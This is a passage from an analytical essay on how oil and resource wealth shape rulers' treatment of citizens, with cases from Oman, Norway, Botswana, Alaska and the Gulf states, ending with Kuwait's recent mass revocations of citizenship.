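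The largest gap concerns oil rulers whom nobody threatens. According to the theory, they should provide less welfare than rulers without oil, but Eibl and Hertog couldn't test this with their method. Morrison finds in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* that dictatorships with more non-tax revenue spend more on social programmes on average. That average includes rulers who face threats, so it can't show how unthreatened rulers behave, but it is a reason not to assume that every unthreatened oil ruler will be a kleptocrat.

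### Rival findings on strength and protest

Mare Sarr and Katharina Wick (2010) looked at the ruler's strength instead of the type of movement. In their model, a ruler and the population compete for the resource, and the ruler can spend on either the army or useful public goods. More resource wealth leads to more public goods if the ruler is relatively bad at winning this contest, and to fewer if the ruler is good at it. They found support for this in data on 57 countries over three decades.

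Sarr and Wick measured the ruler's strength by the number of soldiers per head, and Eibl and Hertog object that they had no measure of the opposition's strength. A ruler may have a large army because the opposition is strong. In oil states, though, this problem could have made Sarr and Wick's finding harder to detect. If threats lead to both larger armies and more welfare, the two should rise together, but Sarr and Wick found less welfare where armies were larger. Their result matters because it suggests that a ruler who becomes strong enough will stop sharing even if people remain angry.

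Mazaheri (2017), in *Oil, Dissent, and Distribution*, finds that ordinary demonstrations and riots can matter too. Oil-rich countries that had them provided better water and sanitation than those that didn't have them. Among countries with mass movements, services were better where the movements were nonviolent.

This seems to conflict with Oman, where the revolt was violent and the new sultan responded by building schools. But the two studies cover different periods. Mazaheri examined year-to-year changes since 1990, and a war can close clinics this year even if it leads the government to build more later. In Eibl and Hertog's results, most of the gains appear only some years after the threat begins.

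Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2019), in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?*, argue that rulers share rents in proportion to the danger the recipients pose. With very high rents per head, as in Qatar, a ruler can make most citizens comfortable enough not to risk a rebellion. In countries with middling rents, such as Algeria and Iraq, people have less to lose, and rich businesses could finance a revolt. Rulers there have a reason to respond to this threat by holding private business back, which leaves the population poorer. The evidence is mostly descriptive, but the argument fits the weak rule of law in those countries.

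### The Gulf spending packages of 2011

In early 2011, mass protests overthrew the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, and the Gulf monarchs feared they might be next. In February and March, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion of new spending, or over $5,000 for each of roughly 19 million citizens. The spending included housing, unemployment benefits and 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police. Oman promised 50,000 government jobs after protests there, and Bahrain's king offered each family about $2,650.

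The episode is a useful check because the threat came from outside the Gulf, so the monarchs' own spending hadn't caused it. High oil prices made the packages affordable but don't explain why the Saudi announcements came within weeks of the Egyptian president's fall.

The protesters had no organised leftist movement behind them, and Saudi Arabia had only small protests. The spending packages therefore suggest that a ruler may spend after seeing a neighbour fall, even without the kind of organisation that Eibl and Hertog consider necessary. Much of the money went on bonuses and government jobs, though, so it isn't evidence of the long-term gains in schooling and health that they measured.

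Offering money didn't always prevent or end an uprising. Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya offered families about $400 each after an uprising began, but it relied mainly on force, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew it. In Bahrain, an uprising began three days after the king's offer. Troops from Saudi Arabia and the UAE arrived in March to support the government while it crushed the protests.

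### Foreign protection instead of popular support

Bahrain's king could survive without winning over the protesters because his neighbours were willing to protect him. A foreign protector can reduce what a ruler gains from providing welfare, just as better police can. Eibl and Hertog cite the political scientist Sean Yom's argument that foreign support lets regimes repress people they would otherwise have to win over.

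But foreign protectors have their own aims. Britain wanted Oman to develop because it feared a revolution and a long war. Obiang's Moroccan guards had no such interest in the people of Equatorial Guinea. Kuwait's rulers needed foreign allies against Iraq, and Michael Herb argues that this is why they gave their citizens an elected parliament as well as welfare.

The worldwide data can't show how often protection leads to neglect. Eibl and Hertog found that their main result still held when they left out threatened regimes that relied on foreign support. Protectors like Britain therefore can't be the whole reason that threatened oil rulers expanded welfare. If anything, the effect of a threat was stronger in regimes without foreign support, as one would expect if protection weakens a ruler's motive to spend on welfare.

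### Whether welfare outlasts the threat

Oman's leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the schools and clinics kept expanding. Hunt and Phillips cite a World Health Organization ranking from roughly twenty years after the revolt ended, which placed Oman's health system eighth out of 191. In 2010 the United Nations ranked Oman first among 135 countries for progress in human development since 1970.

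Eibl and Hertog think welfare states last because cutting them gives people a reason to organise. If the government closes every free clinic on the same day, a million patients who may never have met all have the same complaint.

Oman is weaker evidence of this than it looks. The government defeated one movement but couldn't rule out another, and in 1979 a revolution overthrew the shah of Iran, who had sent troops to save Qaboos. The protests of 2011 showed that Omanis could still alarm their government. Qaboos also stayed in power until 2020, usually with much more oil money than in 1970, so habit, affection and wealth could all have kept the spending going.

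The worldwide test doesn't separate these possibilities, because it counts a country as permanently threatened after its first serious movement. It shows gains over 15 years, but not whether they lasted after the threat ended. Neither Oman nor the test includes a ruler who knew that the population could never threaten the government again. If closing the clinics is dangerous only because people might revolt, such a ruler could close them safely. The welfare state would then depend on the ruler's goodwill or on institutions that could still stop the cuts.

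## Checking the institutions that came before the money: Norway and its contrasts

Norway shares its oil money more widely than almost any other producer, though no revolutionary movement has frightened its government into doing so. The usual explanation is that Norwegians could already hold their government to account when the oil money arrived. If this is right, a forecaster needs to know both whom a government fears and what constrained it before its windfall.

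### How one windfall can raise or lower income

*Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) gives the best-known version of this explanation. In its model, entrepreneurs can be "producers", who run businesses, or "grabbers", who compete for a share of the resource rents, for instance by bribing officials. Institutions determine λ, the amount of rent a producer gets for every dollar a grabber gets. If λ is 0, grabbers get all the rent, and if it is 1, nobody gains by giving up a business to grab.

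Suppose a country has 100 entrepreneurs, rents of 20, and a λ of 0. Eighty of them are producers who earn 1 each, and the other 20 are grabbers who share the rents and also get 1 each, so nobody wants to switch. Total income is 100. Then the rents double to 40, and some producers leave their businesses to become grabbers. Each closure reduces demand for the remaining businesses, so profits drop and more producers leave. This stops when 50 producers earn 0.8 each and 50 grabbers share the 40, also getting 0.8 each. Total income is now 80, so the windfall has made the country poorer. If λ had been 1, nobody would have left a business and income would have risen by the full 20.

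The model also shows how good institutions have to be. If *R* is the rent and *P* is what all the entrepreneurs would earn in total by producing, everyone produces as long as λ is at least

*R* / (*R* + *P*)

With rents of 100 and potential profits of 300, the threshold is 0.25. If the rents grow to 900, the threshold rises to 0.75, so institutions that handle a small windfall well may fail with a large one.

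### Where the curse disappears in the data

Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on 87 countries, using growth in GDP per head from 1965 to 1990. They measured resources by exports of primary products, such as oil, metals and crops, as a share of national income in 1970. Their index of institutional quality, *q*, runs from 0 to 1 and averages ratings of the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risks that a government will seize property or break contracts. They estimated the effect of resources on yearly growth, in percentage points, as

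−14.34 + 15.40*q*

This is the effect of raising the export share from zero to 100 per cent of national income, so a rise of 10 percentage points has a tenth of the effect. The effect is zero when *q* is 0.93, and 15 of the 87 countries had a higher *q*.

For Norway, with a score of 0.96, the formula gives −14.34 + 14.78, or +0.44. Extra exports worth 10 per cent of national income would add only about 0.04 points to yearly growth. For Nigeria, with a score of 0.31, the same exports would subtract 0.96 points a year. After 25 years, Nigeria's economy would be about a fifth smaller than it would have been without them.

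| Country | Institutional quality | Predicted change in yearly growth from extra exports worth 10% of national income | Actual yearly growth, 1965–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.96 | +0.04 points | 3.05% |
| Botswana | 0.70 | −0.36 points | 5.71% |
| Venezuela | 0.56 | −0.57 points | −0.84% |
| Indonesia | 0.37 | −0.86 points | 4.74% |
| Nigeria | 0.31 | −0.96 points | 1.89% |

The threshold of 0.93 is uncertain because it changes a lot with the resources and countries included. When Mehlum and colleagues count only minerals, their estimates imply a threshold of about 0.60, which 33 countries, including Botswana, exceed. When they leave out Africa, the implied threshold is 0.99 and the role of institutions is no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The data therefore provide stronger evidence that institutions matter than for any particular threshold.

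This result has bigger problems as a basis for forecasting how a regime treats people. The outcome is growth, and the index mostly measures how safe a business is from the state. Singapore scores 0.86 despite having little political competition. The ratings also date from the 1980s, late in the period, so some countries may have scored well because they had grown rich. Norway's exports in 1970 were products like fish and timber, because its oil had hardly begun to flow. The sample also includes none of the Gulf monarchies, the states a forecaster would most want in it.

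The growth curse may be weak. Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016), in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, pooled 605 estimates from 43 studies and found little overall support for it after accounting for publication bias and differences in method. But according to the working-paper version, whether a study includes an interaction between resources and institutions is among the choices that best explain why studies disagree. One would expect this if resources help some countries and hurt others.

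### What politicians do with a boom

Mehlum and colleagues explain how entrepreneurs behave, while Robinson and colleagues explain how politicians behave. A politician who may lose office undervalues oil left in the ground. Suppose a barrel is worth $60 now and $100 later, after allowing for the wait. A leader with an even chance of still being in power then values the later sale at only $50, so he pumps the oil now.

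A lasting boom makes power more valuable, so the leader spends more on keeping it, in the model by giving supporters public jobs. Jobs work better than a promise of cash after the election because he can hand them out beforehand and firing people is costly. If the hiring raises his chance of survival to 70 per cent, he now values the later sale at $70 and leaves the oil in the ground. The boom has improved his management of the oil but also moved workers out of productive jobs, so total income can rise or fall.

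Robinson and colleagues argue that the same logic applies to a dictator, who has to keep a smaller winning coalition loyal. In Zambia, whose government relied largely on copper revenue, public employment grew by 7.2 per cent a year between 1966 and 1980 while private employment shrank by 6.2 per cent a year. They recommend making politicians accountable and hiring officials on merit, and in their model merit hiring alone could remove the resource curse.

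Suharto, Indonesia's dictator, partly adopted this remedy by putting American-trained economists in charge of economic policy, and the country grew quickly despite its low score for institutions. He also ruled for three decades and his family became extremely rich, so competent economic management didn't require much accountability.

Patronage can benefit the people who receive it, so an institution that is bad for growth may still be good for most citizens. The Gulf's guaranteed government jobs are close to what Robinson and colleagues count as waste, but they provide an income for the families that hold them.

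*The resource curse*, a cross-country test of the two models, supports only the importance of institutions that govern the private sector. Secure contracts may therefore matter more for growth than accountable politicians, but this doesn't settle what protects people's health or their vote.

### Whether democracies stay democratic

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, looked at political rights directly. They mainly studied what happens after the peak of discoveries, the year after which new finds begin to decline, though people sometimes cite the study as showing what happens after a country finds oil. They reasoned that rulers would tighten their control over the remaining oil after the peak. For each of 12 developing countries, they built a comparison from a weighted mix of countries that had no such peak and had similar democracy scores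 beforehand.

On average, the oil countries ended up 8 per cent less democratic than their comparisons. The only two with strong democracies beforehand, India and Colombia, showed no significant change. Masi and Ricciuti conclude that existing democratic institutions protect a country from the political curse.

Two countries are weak evidence for that conclusion, and neither was a rentier state. In the years before the peak, total natural resource rents were about 2 per cent of GDP in India and 7 per cent in Colombia. The study also had to drop Malaysia, another fairly democratic country, because no mix of other countries matched it well.

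Some of the comparisons are odd too. The stand-in for Viet Nam is about 36 per cent Bulgaria and 30 per cent Mali, which both democratised around 1990. Viet Nam didn't, but its Communist Party is a more obvious reason for that than its oil. The stand-in for Brazil is mostly Portugal, and when Masi and Ricciuti left Portugal out, the estimated effect on Brazilian democracy changed from harmful to beneficial.

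Even where oil does weaken democracy, people may live better. Brock Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied major discoveries since 1950 in countries that had not been rich in resources before. On average, education and income rose and infant mortality fell, while democratic institutions got worse. Accountability therefore can't be the only route to good material treatment. It also can't explain why Oman built clinics and Equatorial Guinea didn't, since people in neither country could hold their ruler to account when the money came.

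### How Norway bound its politicians

Norway became independent in 1905 and, apart from the German occupation of 1940–45, has been a democracy ever since. When the American company Phillips found the Ekofisk field in the North Sea in 1969, the country had competitive parties, independent courts, a critical press and an honest civil service. It also collected taxes worth about a third of GDP, so the government was used to depending on its citizens' work for revenue and explaining how it spent the money.

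The state had already claimed the seabed in 1963. In 1972 parliament set up a state oil company, Statoil, and a separate regulator, so that the company would not regulate itself. Foreign firms could drill, but most of the rent went to the state. The combined tax rate on oil profits is now 78 per cent, and the state also owns direct stakes in many fields.

Norway had a parliament and a tax system before it had oil money, but restraint in spending that money came later. In the 1970s Norwegian governments borrowed heavily against oil income they had not yet received. Parliament passed the law creating the oil fund only in 1990, after some expensive mistakes, and the finance ministry made the first deposit in 1996.

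Norway now puts all the state's net income from oil and gas into the fund, and money can leave only when parliament votes to transfer it to the budget. Under a spending rule from 2001, these transfers should over time equal the fund's expected return after inflation. Governments first estimated that return at 4 per cent and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. The government may spend more in a bad year but should spend less in a good one.

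The fund invests only abroad, so ministers cannot use it to rescue a shipyard in a marginal constituency. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund* (2017) describes the fund's purpose as building wealth for current and future generations. The central bank manages the fund and publishes its holdings and performance, so journalists and opposition parties can check the government's figures.

In October 2026 the fund was worth $2.3 trillion, despite losing 278 billion kroner in the third quarter, according to trend's *Norwegens Staatsfonds mit Milliardenverlust* (2026). It owned about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. Its value was roughly $410,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. A 3 per cent annual withdrawal would be about $12,000 per person, more than the total rents per head of Oman or Equatorial Guinea in the period Eibl and Hertog compared.

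Norway has made it hard for any one politician to take the oil money or hide where it went, but politicians still make decisions about both the oil and the money. Robinson and colleagues say themselves that the government decides how many exploration areas to offer to companies, and that parliament argues every year about how to spend the fund's money. They therefore exaggerate when they write that Norway has completely depoliticised its oil and taken the rents out of politicians' hands.

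### What keeps the rules binding

The spending rule isn't a law, and any majority in parliament could abandon it. The government spent more than 3 per cent in 2020 to get through the pandemic. The rule holds because the main parties accept it and because a government that broke it for its own benefit would give the opposition a strong campaign issue. It therefore depends on elections, which raises the harder question of what protects elections.

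In *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, Wiens (2013) models a ruler who serves citizens in general if he needs their support to stay in power and they can credibly withdraw it, unless he needs the support of a small elite more. Oil income makes citizens' taxes less important, so a ruler without constraints has no reason to create any once the oil arrives. But if firm constraints already exist, citizens keep their influence because the ruler still needs their votes.

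This explains why timing matters, but it partly assumes that a government that loses an election will leave office, which is what a forecaster wants to know. Votes are valuable only if it does. A Norwegian prime minister who refused to leave would need civil servants to keep working, police officers and conscripts to obey, and taxpayers to keep paying, and all of them could refuse. Wiens doesn't examine whether the constraints would survive if the government could replace these people, and he offers no systematic test of his claim.

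Norway can't supply the missing evidence, because its government still needs its citizens. Transfers from the fund pay for only about a quarter of government spending. The experiments in Indonesia and Congo suggest that people watch a government more closely when they think of its money as their own taxes. Norwegians might watch a $2.3 trillion fund just as closely if they paid no tax, but nobody has observed them in that situation.

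The balance is slowly shifting, though. Gullström (2026) reports in *Oljefonden passerar 22 000 miljarder* that the fund now earns more than Norway's oil exports. Investment returns require even less Norwegian labour than oil does, since fewer than a thousand people manage the fund. If the fund doubled in size relative to the economy, the same 3 per cent could pay for about half of today's government spending. Norway would then be a better test of whether a democracy can remain accountable to taxpayers it no longer needs.

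### Botswana and Alaska

Botswana is the best evidence that a country can manage resource wealth well without being rich beforehand. It was among the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966, and geologists found its first big diamond deposit the following year. Its elected government put mineral rights under national control, even though the first mine was on land belonging to the president's own people. The state came to own half of the main diamond company and spent much of its diamond income on roads, schools and clinics. In 1994 it set up a fund to save some of the rest.

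Robinson and colleagues credit Botswana's institutions with most of its success. Tswana chiefs long had to defend their decisions in public assemblies, and the new state kept much of that practice. But Botswana's score of 0.70 is well below the threshold of 0.93 that Mehlum and colleagues estimated, and its democracy was only a year old when diamonds were discovered. Good outcomes may not require institutions as old or as strong as Norway's.

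Botswana's record has limits. Its income inequality is among the highest in the world, and one party won every election for 58 years. That party lost badly in 2024, during a slump in diamond sales, and handed over power peacefully. It's encouraging that a ruling party gave up control of the diamonds, though they were worth much less than usual at the time.

Alaska shares its oil rents with residents in cash. After selling oil leases for $900 million in 1969, the state spent the money within a few years, and many Alaskans felt they had gained little from it. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

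Alaska is closer than Norway to being a democracy that doesn't depend on taxing its residents. It abolished its income tax in 1980, has no state sales tax, and for decades got more than four-fifths of its general revenue from oil. Its politicians still have to compete for votes, and cutting the dividend is one of the easiest ways to lose votes.

The dividend was less secure than the fund. When oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the 2016 payment, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature didn't have to follow the old formula. The fund's capital has remained intact because spending it would require another constitutional amendment. This suggests that the legal form of a promise to share rents affects whether it is kept, at least where courts can enforce it.

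Alaska can't show whether a sovereign government funded by oil would stay democratic. A governor who cancelled elections would face federal courts and, eventually, federal troops. The federal government also taxes Alaskans' incomes, and residents who dislike their state government can move to another state.

### How much one rich democracy can prove

In a LessWrong discussion of whether AI would lead the powerful to discard everyone else, some participants brought up Nigeria and Congo. One commenter replied that neither country had been rich or democratic before it had resource money, whereas Norway had been both and had stayed democratic. The commenter added that Norway was the only country that met both conditions, and that its oil rent was far below the 95 per cent of GDP they were imagining.

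Both caveats are serious. A single survivor is compatible with almost any underlying survival rate. Even if only one in ten such democracies survived, Norway could easily be that one. A forecaster who starts by treating every survival rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely should raise the expected rate from 50 to 67 per cent after seeing one survivor.

Britain, the Netherlands, Denmark, Canada and Australia were also rich democracies when they developed large oil or gas fields, and all of them stayed democratic. Adding them to Norway gives six survivors out of six, and the same calculation then gives 88 per cent. But their rents were mostly a smaller part of government revenue than Norway's, so the extra cases are mainly evidence that rich democracies survive modest windfalls.

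The commenter also argued that great abundance makes a coup less tempting, because people who already have nearly everything they want gain little from seizing more. This is plausible for someone who wants a comfortable life, but much less so for someone who wants power itself or fears what a rival would do with it. In the model of Mehlum and colleagues, a larger rent also requires better institutions. Norway can't settle the disagreement because its rents never came close to replacing the rest of its economy.

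Poorer or much smaller democracies have come closer. Petroleum has provided most of Timor-Leste's government revenue since soon after the country became independent in 2002. It set up a fund modelled partly on Norway's, and its governments have left office after losing elections. Yet a 2020 survey found that almost half of its young children were stunted, a far higher share than in Equatorial Guinea. The country started out poor and devastated by war, but its voters still haven't obtained decent nutrition for their children.

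The Pacific island of Nauru is the more extreme case. In the 1970s phosphate mining gave its few thousand citizens one of the highest incomes in the world. Foreigners did most of the digging, and citizens paid no income tax and received free health care and schooling. Nauru kept holding competitive elections throughout the boom, but its elected governments lost most of the national trust fund through extravagance and bad investments, including a failed London musical about Leonardo da Vinci. By the early 2000s the country was nearly bankrupt.

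## Checking who counts as a citizen: migrants, the stateless and the expelled

Like Nauru, the Gulf monarchies have relied on foreigners to do most of the work, but on a far larger scale. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the UAE are foreigners. An account of how those two governments treat their citizens therefore covers only about a tenth of the people they rule.

### What a Gulf citizen receives

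Besides health care and schooling, the state gives Kuwaitis subsidised housing and utilities, interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (2025). Most Kuwaitis with a job work for the government, which usually pays more than private firms and asks for shorter hours.

Noria Research's *Citizenship Rent and GCC Development Models* calls such benefits "citizenship rents" and uses public wages and subsidies as a rough measure of them. In 2020/21, wages and subsidies took up 71 per cent of Kuwait's budget. The paper's figure of $75 billion for them can't be right, because the government spent only about $70 billion in total that year. Seventy-one per cent of that is roughly $50 billion, or more than $30,000 per citizen, though some of the wages went to foreign state employees.

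Citizens can also make money from foreigners. For decades most Gulf states required a foreign investor to have a local partner who owned at least 51 per cent of the company, and many citizens collected a yearly fee for little more than lending their names. Governments have since relaxed that rule. A citizen with a registered business may also obtain permits for workers the business doesn't need and sell the permits to migrants, which is illegal but common.

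### Workers without political claims

The Gulf states need a great deal of labour, but most of it comes from foreigners, who have no claim on the government. Foreigners are about two-thirds of the population in Kuwait, a little over half in Bahrain and about two-fifths in Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their share of the workforce is higher in every Gulf state, from roughly three-quarters in Saudi Arabia to about 95 per cent in Qatar.

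Under the sponsorship system (*kafala*), a migrant's right to live in the country depends on a particular employer. In the strictest version, workers can't change jobs or leave the country without that employer's permission. If a worker leaves the job because the wages have stopped, the employer can report them as an absconder, which may lead to arrest and deportation. Many migrants also owe a recruiter at home months' worth of pay, so they can't afford to return with nothing.

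Qatar had removed most of these restrictions by 2020, at least on paper, and now has a minimum wage of about $275 a month. Kuwait tightened its rules in July 2025, when it began requiring foreigners who work for private firms to get their employer's approval before they travel.

The threat of deportation also makes migrants much less dangerous to a ruler. Iranian oil workers helped bring down the shah by striking, but a Gulf government can deport strikers and recruit replacements. Even skilled workers whom a country has relied on for decades can be replaced. About 400,000 Palestinians lived in Kuwait before Iraq invaded in 1990, and many of them taught in its schools or worked in its ministries. After the Palestinian leadership sided with Iraq, Kuwait's government treated the whole community as disloyal, and only a small fraction remained within months of the war's end.

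Most migrants come to the Gulf because they can earn several times what they would at home, so they aren't simply victims of the arrangement. The economist Glen Weyl has argued that the Gulf states do more to reduce global inequality, relative to their size, than rich democracies do, because they let in so many poor workers. The Gulf states can afford to admit so many partly because they offer each migrant so little. If each migrant became entitled to $30,000 a year in benefits, these governments would admit very few.

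Hanieh (2015), in *Capital, Labor, and State*, criticises rentier theory for neglecting class. Migrants are a good reason to take this criticism seriously. They make up most of the Gulf's working class, and a theory in which the ruler receives oil money as a gift and shares it with the people leaves them out.

### How high rents divide citizens from business

In most countries, citizens benefit when private firms grow, because the firms employ them and pay taxes that fund their services. Michael Herb's book *The Wages of Oil* (2014) argues that this stops being true where rents per citizen are very high. In Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE, the state can offer most citizens a better job than any private firm would, and businesses pay little tax. A new hotel or factory therefore brings more foreigners and traffic but adds little to citizens' wages or services. In Saudi Arabia, Oman and Bahrain, where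 rents per citizen are lower, the state can't employ every citizen, so many have to compete with migrants for private jobs.

Kuwait and the UAE had similar economies but developed differently. Herb argues that this was because only Kuwait had a parliament with real power. Its members pressed for higher public pay and distrusted deals that would mainly enrich business. In 2008, under pressure from parliament, the government cancelled a $17 billion petrochemical venture with the American company Dow, and it later paid Dow about $2.2 billion in damages. In the UAE, no elected body could object to what the ruling families wanted. Those families own land and large companies, so they gained directly from growth, and they built a much more diversified economy in which citizens became a small minority. Emiratis still received generous benefits but had no say in whether their country should grow this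 way.

Herb's earlier book, *All in the Family* (1999), describes the group closest to power. In most Gulf monarchies the ruler's relatives run the important ministries, such as defence and the interior, and hold many lesser posts. A prince who loses a struggle over the succession usually accepts another office, since he would lose far more if the monarchy fell. The family can also replace an incompetent ruler without a revolution. The kings of Egypt, Iraq and Libya largely kept their relatives out of government, and army officers overthrew all three. A Gulf ruler's winning coalition is therefore much bigger than his circle of friends, but it can still be a tiny part of the citizenry.

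Ordinary citizens don't all get equal shares either. Bahrain's ruling family is Sunni, while most citizens are probably Shia. The political scientist Justin Gengler surveyed Bahraini households in 2009 and found that Shia were less likely than Sunnis to have government jobs and almost entirely absent from the police and army. His book *Group Conflict and Political Mobilization in Bahrain and the Arab Gulf* (2015) argues that the government rewards people it already trusts instead of buying the loyalty of those it fears. Money may not buy that loyalty, because Gengler found that sect predicted a household's political views much better than economic position did. The government has also recruited Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Syria into its security forces and made many of them citizens.

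Bahrain complicates Eibl and Hertog's finding that rulers of oil states expand welfare when they are threatened. If a ruler can tell from people's names and villages which group is dangerous, it may be cheaper to pay another group to guard against that group than to expand welfare.

### The cost of each extra citizen

In a rentier state, an extra citizen brings in almost no revenue but is entitled to a share of the rent. If citizens split a fixed sum equally, removing a fraction *s* of them raises everyone else's share by

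*s* / (1 − *s*)

Removing one citizen in twenty raises each remaining citizen's share by about 5 per cent, and removing one in five raises it by 25 per cent. Those citizens therefore have a financial reason to accept an expulsion, or at least no financial reason to resist it.

The ruler can apply the earlier test for generosity to each group separately. Suppose a group of 100,000 people costs $30,000 per person, or $3 billion a year, and the ruler values staying in power at $400 billion. Counting them as citizens is worth the money only if it lowers the yearly risk of losing power by more than 0.75 percentage points. A scattered group with no weapons and few allies probably can't affect the risk that much.

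This incentive should affect admissions more than expulsions, because expulsion, like a welfare cut, gives people a new grievance. The Gulf's record mostly fits. All six monarchies make naturalisation very difficult, and Noria Research notes that Oman tightened its requirements again in 2025. Mass expulsion of existing citizens has been much rarer.

### The Bidoon

Kuwait has excluded the Bidoon since it first defined its citizens. They are stateless people, most of them born and raised in Kuwait, and their name comes from the Arabic for "without". New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* traces them to northern tribes that moved across the area before it had borders. The nationality law of 1959 made people citizens by origin if their families had settled in Kuwait before 1920. Townspeople could often prove this with land deeds and birth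 certificates, but Bedouin herders seldom had any documents.

The Gulf Centre for Human Rights, a campaign group, puts the number of Bidoon at over 90,000 in *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements* (Stockwood, 2026). The government treats them as illegal residents who are hiding another nationality, and they have no reliable right to public services or jobs.

The history of the Bidoon shows that a government may not look after the people who defend it. Before 1990 they filled most of the lowest ranks of Kuwait's army, as the political scientist Claire Beaugrand points out in Jadaliyya's *Denaturalization in Kuwait*, a discussion among scholars. After the Iraqi occupation, the government accused them of treason. Their service hadn't earned them citizenship, and it didn't protect them once the government decided it could manage without them.

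### Kuwait's revocations since 2024

Kuwait's emir, Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, came to power in December 2023. He dissolved parliament in February 2024. An election followed in April, but on 10 May he dissolved the new parliament and suspended several articles of the constitution. The revocations of citizenship had begun in March with 11 people, including the exiled founder of an Islamist party, and they accelerated late that year.

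The best count of citizenship revocations in Kuwait comes from the Newsroom Initiative, an independent tracker that adds up the decrees in the official gazette. By 15 April 2026 it had recorded 71,059, equal to 4.6 per cent of Kuwait's 1.545 million citizens, New Lines Magazine reports. The government then revoked the citizenship of more than 2,000 people in June, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026), and at least 415 in October, according to Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026). Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported the latest batch on 6 December. These three batches alone would bring the total to about 73,500. The interior minister put the total at close to 50,000 in August 2025, and the government stopped announcing regular totals the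 following month.

The number who have lost their citizenship is higher, because children and grandchildren can lose it along with the person named in the decree. Stockwood and New Lines Magazine both give 250,000 to 300,000, which would be 16 to 19 per cent of all citizens. That may be too high, because at least 31,703 of the people in the gazette were wives of Kuwaiti men, and their children keep the father's nationality. For the total to reach 250,000, four or five relatives would need to have lost citizenship along with each of the others. That is plausible for a man naturalised in the 1960s who now has grandchildren, but high for an average. Campaigners quoted in Middle East Eye's *Kuwait citizenship crackdown leaves widows stateless and critics in exile* suggest a total of up to 200,000.

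The government has used several legal grounds:

- **Fraud and dual nationality.** Kuwait doesn't allow its citizens to hold a second nationality, and the authorities may now use DNA tests to check whether people are related to the citizens they claim as parents.
- **Marriage.** A decree of December 2024 ended the route to citizenship for foreign wives and applied this retroactively, to women naturalised since 1987.
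- **Conduct.** The authorities can strip people for "moral turpitude or dishonesty" or for threatening state security, which includes criticising the emir.
- **Services to the nation.** The government has withdrawn citizenship that it had once granted as an honour, including that of the singer Nawal al-Kuwaitiya and a goalkeeper from Kuwait's 1982 World Cup team.

Amendments in 2026 gave Kuwait's executive wider power to revoke citizenship, even from citizens by origin, and the law now bars naturalised citizens and their descendants from voting or standing for office, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). People who lose their citizenship can appeal to a committee that the cabinet appointed, but not to a court.

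Stockwood reports that people without valid identity papers lose access to banks, schools, health care and pensions. Many of the wives had given up another nationality to become Kuwaiti, so they are now stateless. Middle East Eye describes a woman born in Kuwait who became a citizen by marriage and later divorced her husband after domestic abuse. When she said publicly that she would recover her citizenship through the law, the authorities cut off her phone line and health care. They eventually deported her to Egypt, while her children stayed in Kuwait.

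### Why the government did it

The official explanation for the revocations is fraud, and Kuwait did have a problem with it. New Lines Magazine describes a stateless shepherd who gave an official three sheep and received the file of a citizen who couldn't be found, with the shepherd's photograph in place of the other man's. Some batches fit the official explanation. At least 464 people lost their citizenship on one day in March 2025, and the government accused 451 of them of forgery and fraud. But IMI Daily's *Kuwait Committee to Revoke Another 5,800 Citizenships* describes a batch of about 5,800 in which only 128 cases involved fraud and four involved dual nationality. The 31,703 wives, who had become citizens legally, make up about 45 per cent of the cases recorded by April 2026.

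The cost of each extra citizen would suggest that the government revoked citizenships to save money. Andrew McIntosh of the rights group Salam told Middle East Eye that the revocations were partly a way to preserve welfare and public jobs without ruining the economy. At $30,000 per person per year, removing 71,059 people would save about $2.1 billion a year, or 3 per cent of what the government spent in 2020/21. If 250,000 people lost all state support, the government would save more than 10 per cent.

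The details don't fit this motive very well. Foreign wives are the largest group and would provide much of the saving, yet the government has let some of them keep their jobs or benefits. It also reportedly stripped the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar of his citizenship, though he is unlikely to have been a burden on the welfare system. And Kuwait has one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds, while Bahrain and Oman, which have less to spend on each citizen, have not revoked citizenship on this scale.

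Identity politics explains the choice of victims better. Since at least 2009, a nativist movement had been demanding that Kuwait belong to the families who settled there before 1920. That excludes foreign wives, children of foreign fathers and naturalised artists. The emir adopted the movement's language, praying in 2025 for a Kuwait "free of the impurities that have clung to it". When an interviewer suggested that there might soon be fewer Kuwaitis, the interior minister answered, "Let the population be whatever it will", so long as it consisted of native families. His answer suggests that balancing the budget was not his main aim.

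The emir's wish for more power explains the timing of the revocations better than nativism does, since nativists had been making the same demands for years. In the 1960s and 1970s a senior member of the ruling family, Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, registered large numbers of Bedouin as citizens by origin because he wanted to become crown prince and parliament had to confirm the choice. The Bedouin share of voters rose from 21 per cent in 1963 to 45 per cent in 1975. After the Iraqi occupation the ruling family wanted democratic legitimacy abroad, so it extended political rights further. The descendants of those Bedouin later became the core of the opposition. Once the emir had closed parliament, he no longer needed anyone's vote, and no member could question his ministers about the revocations.

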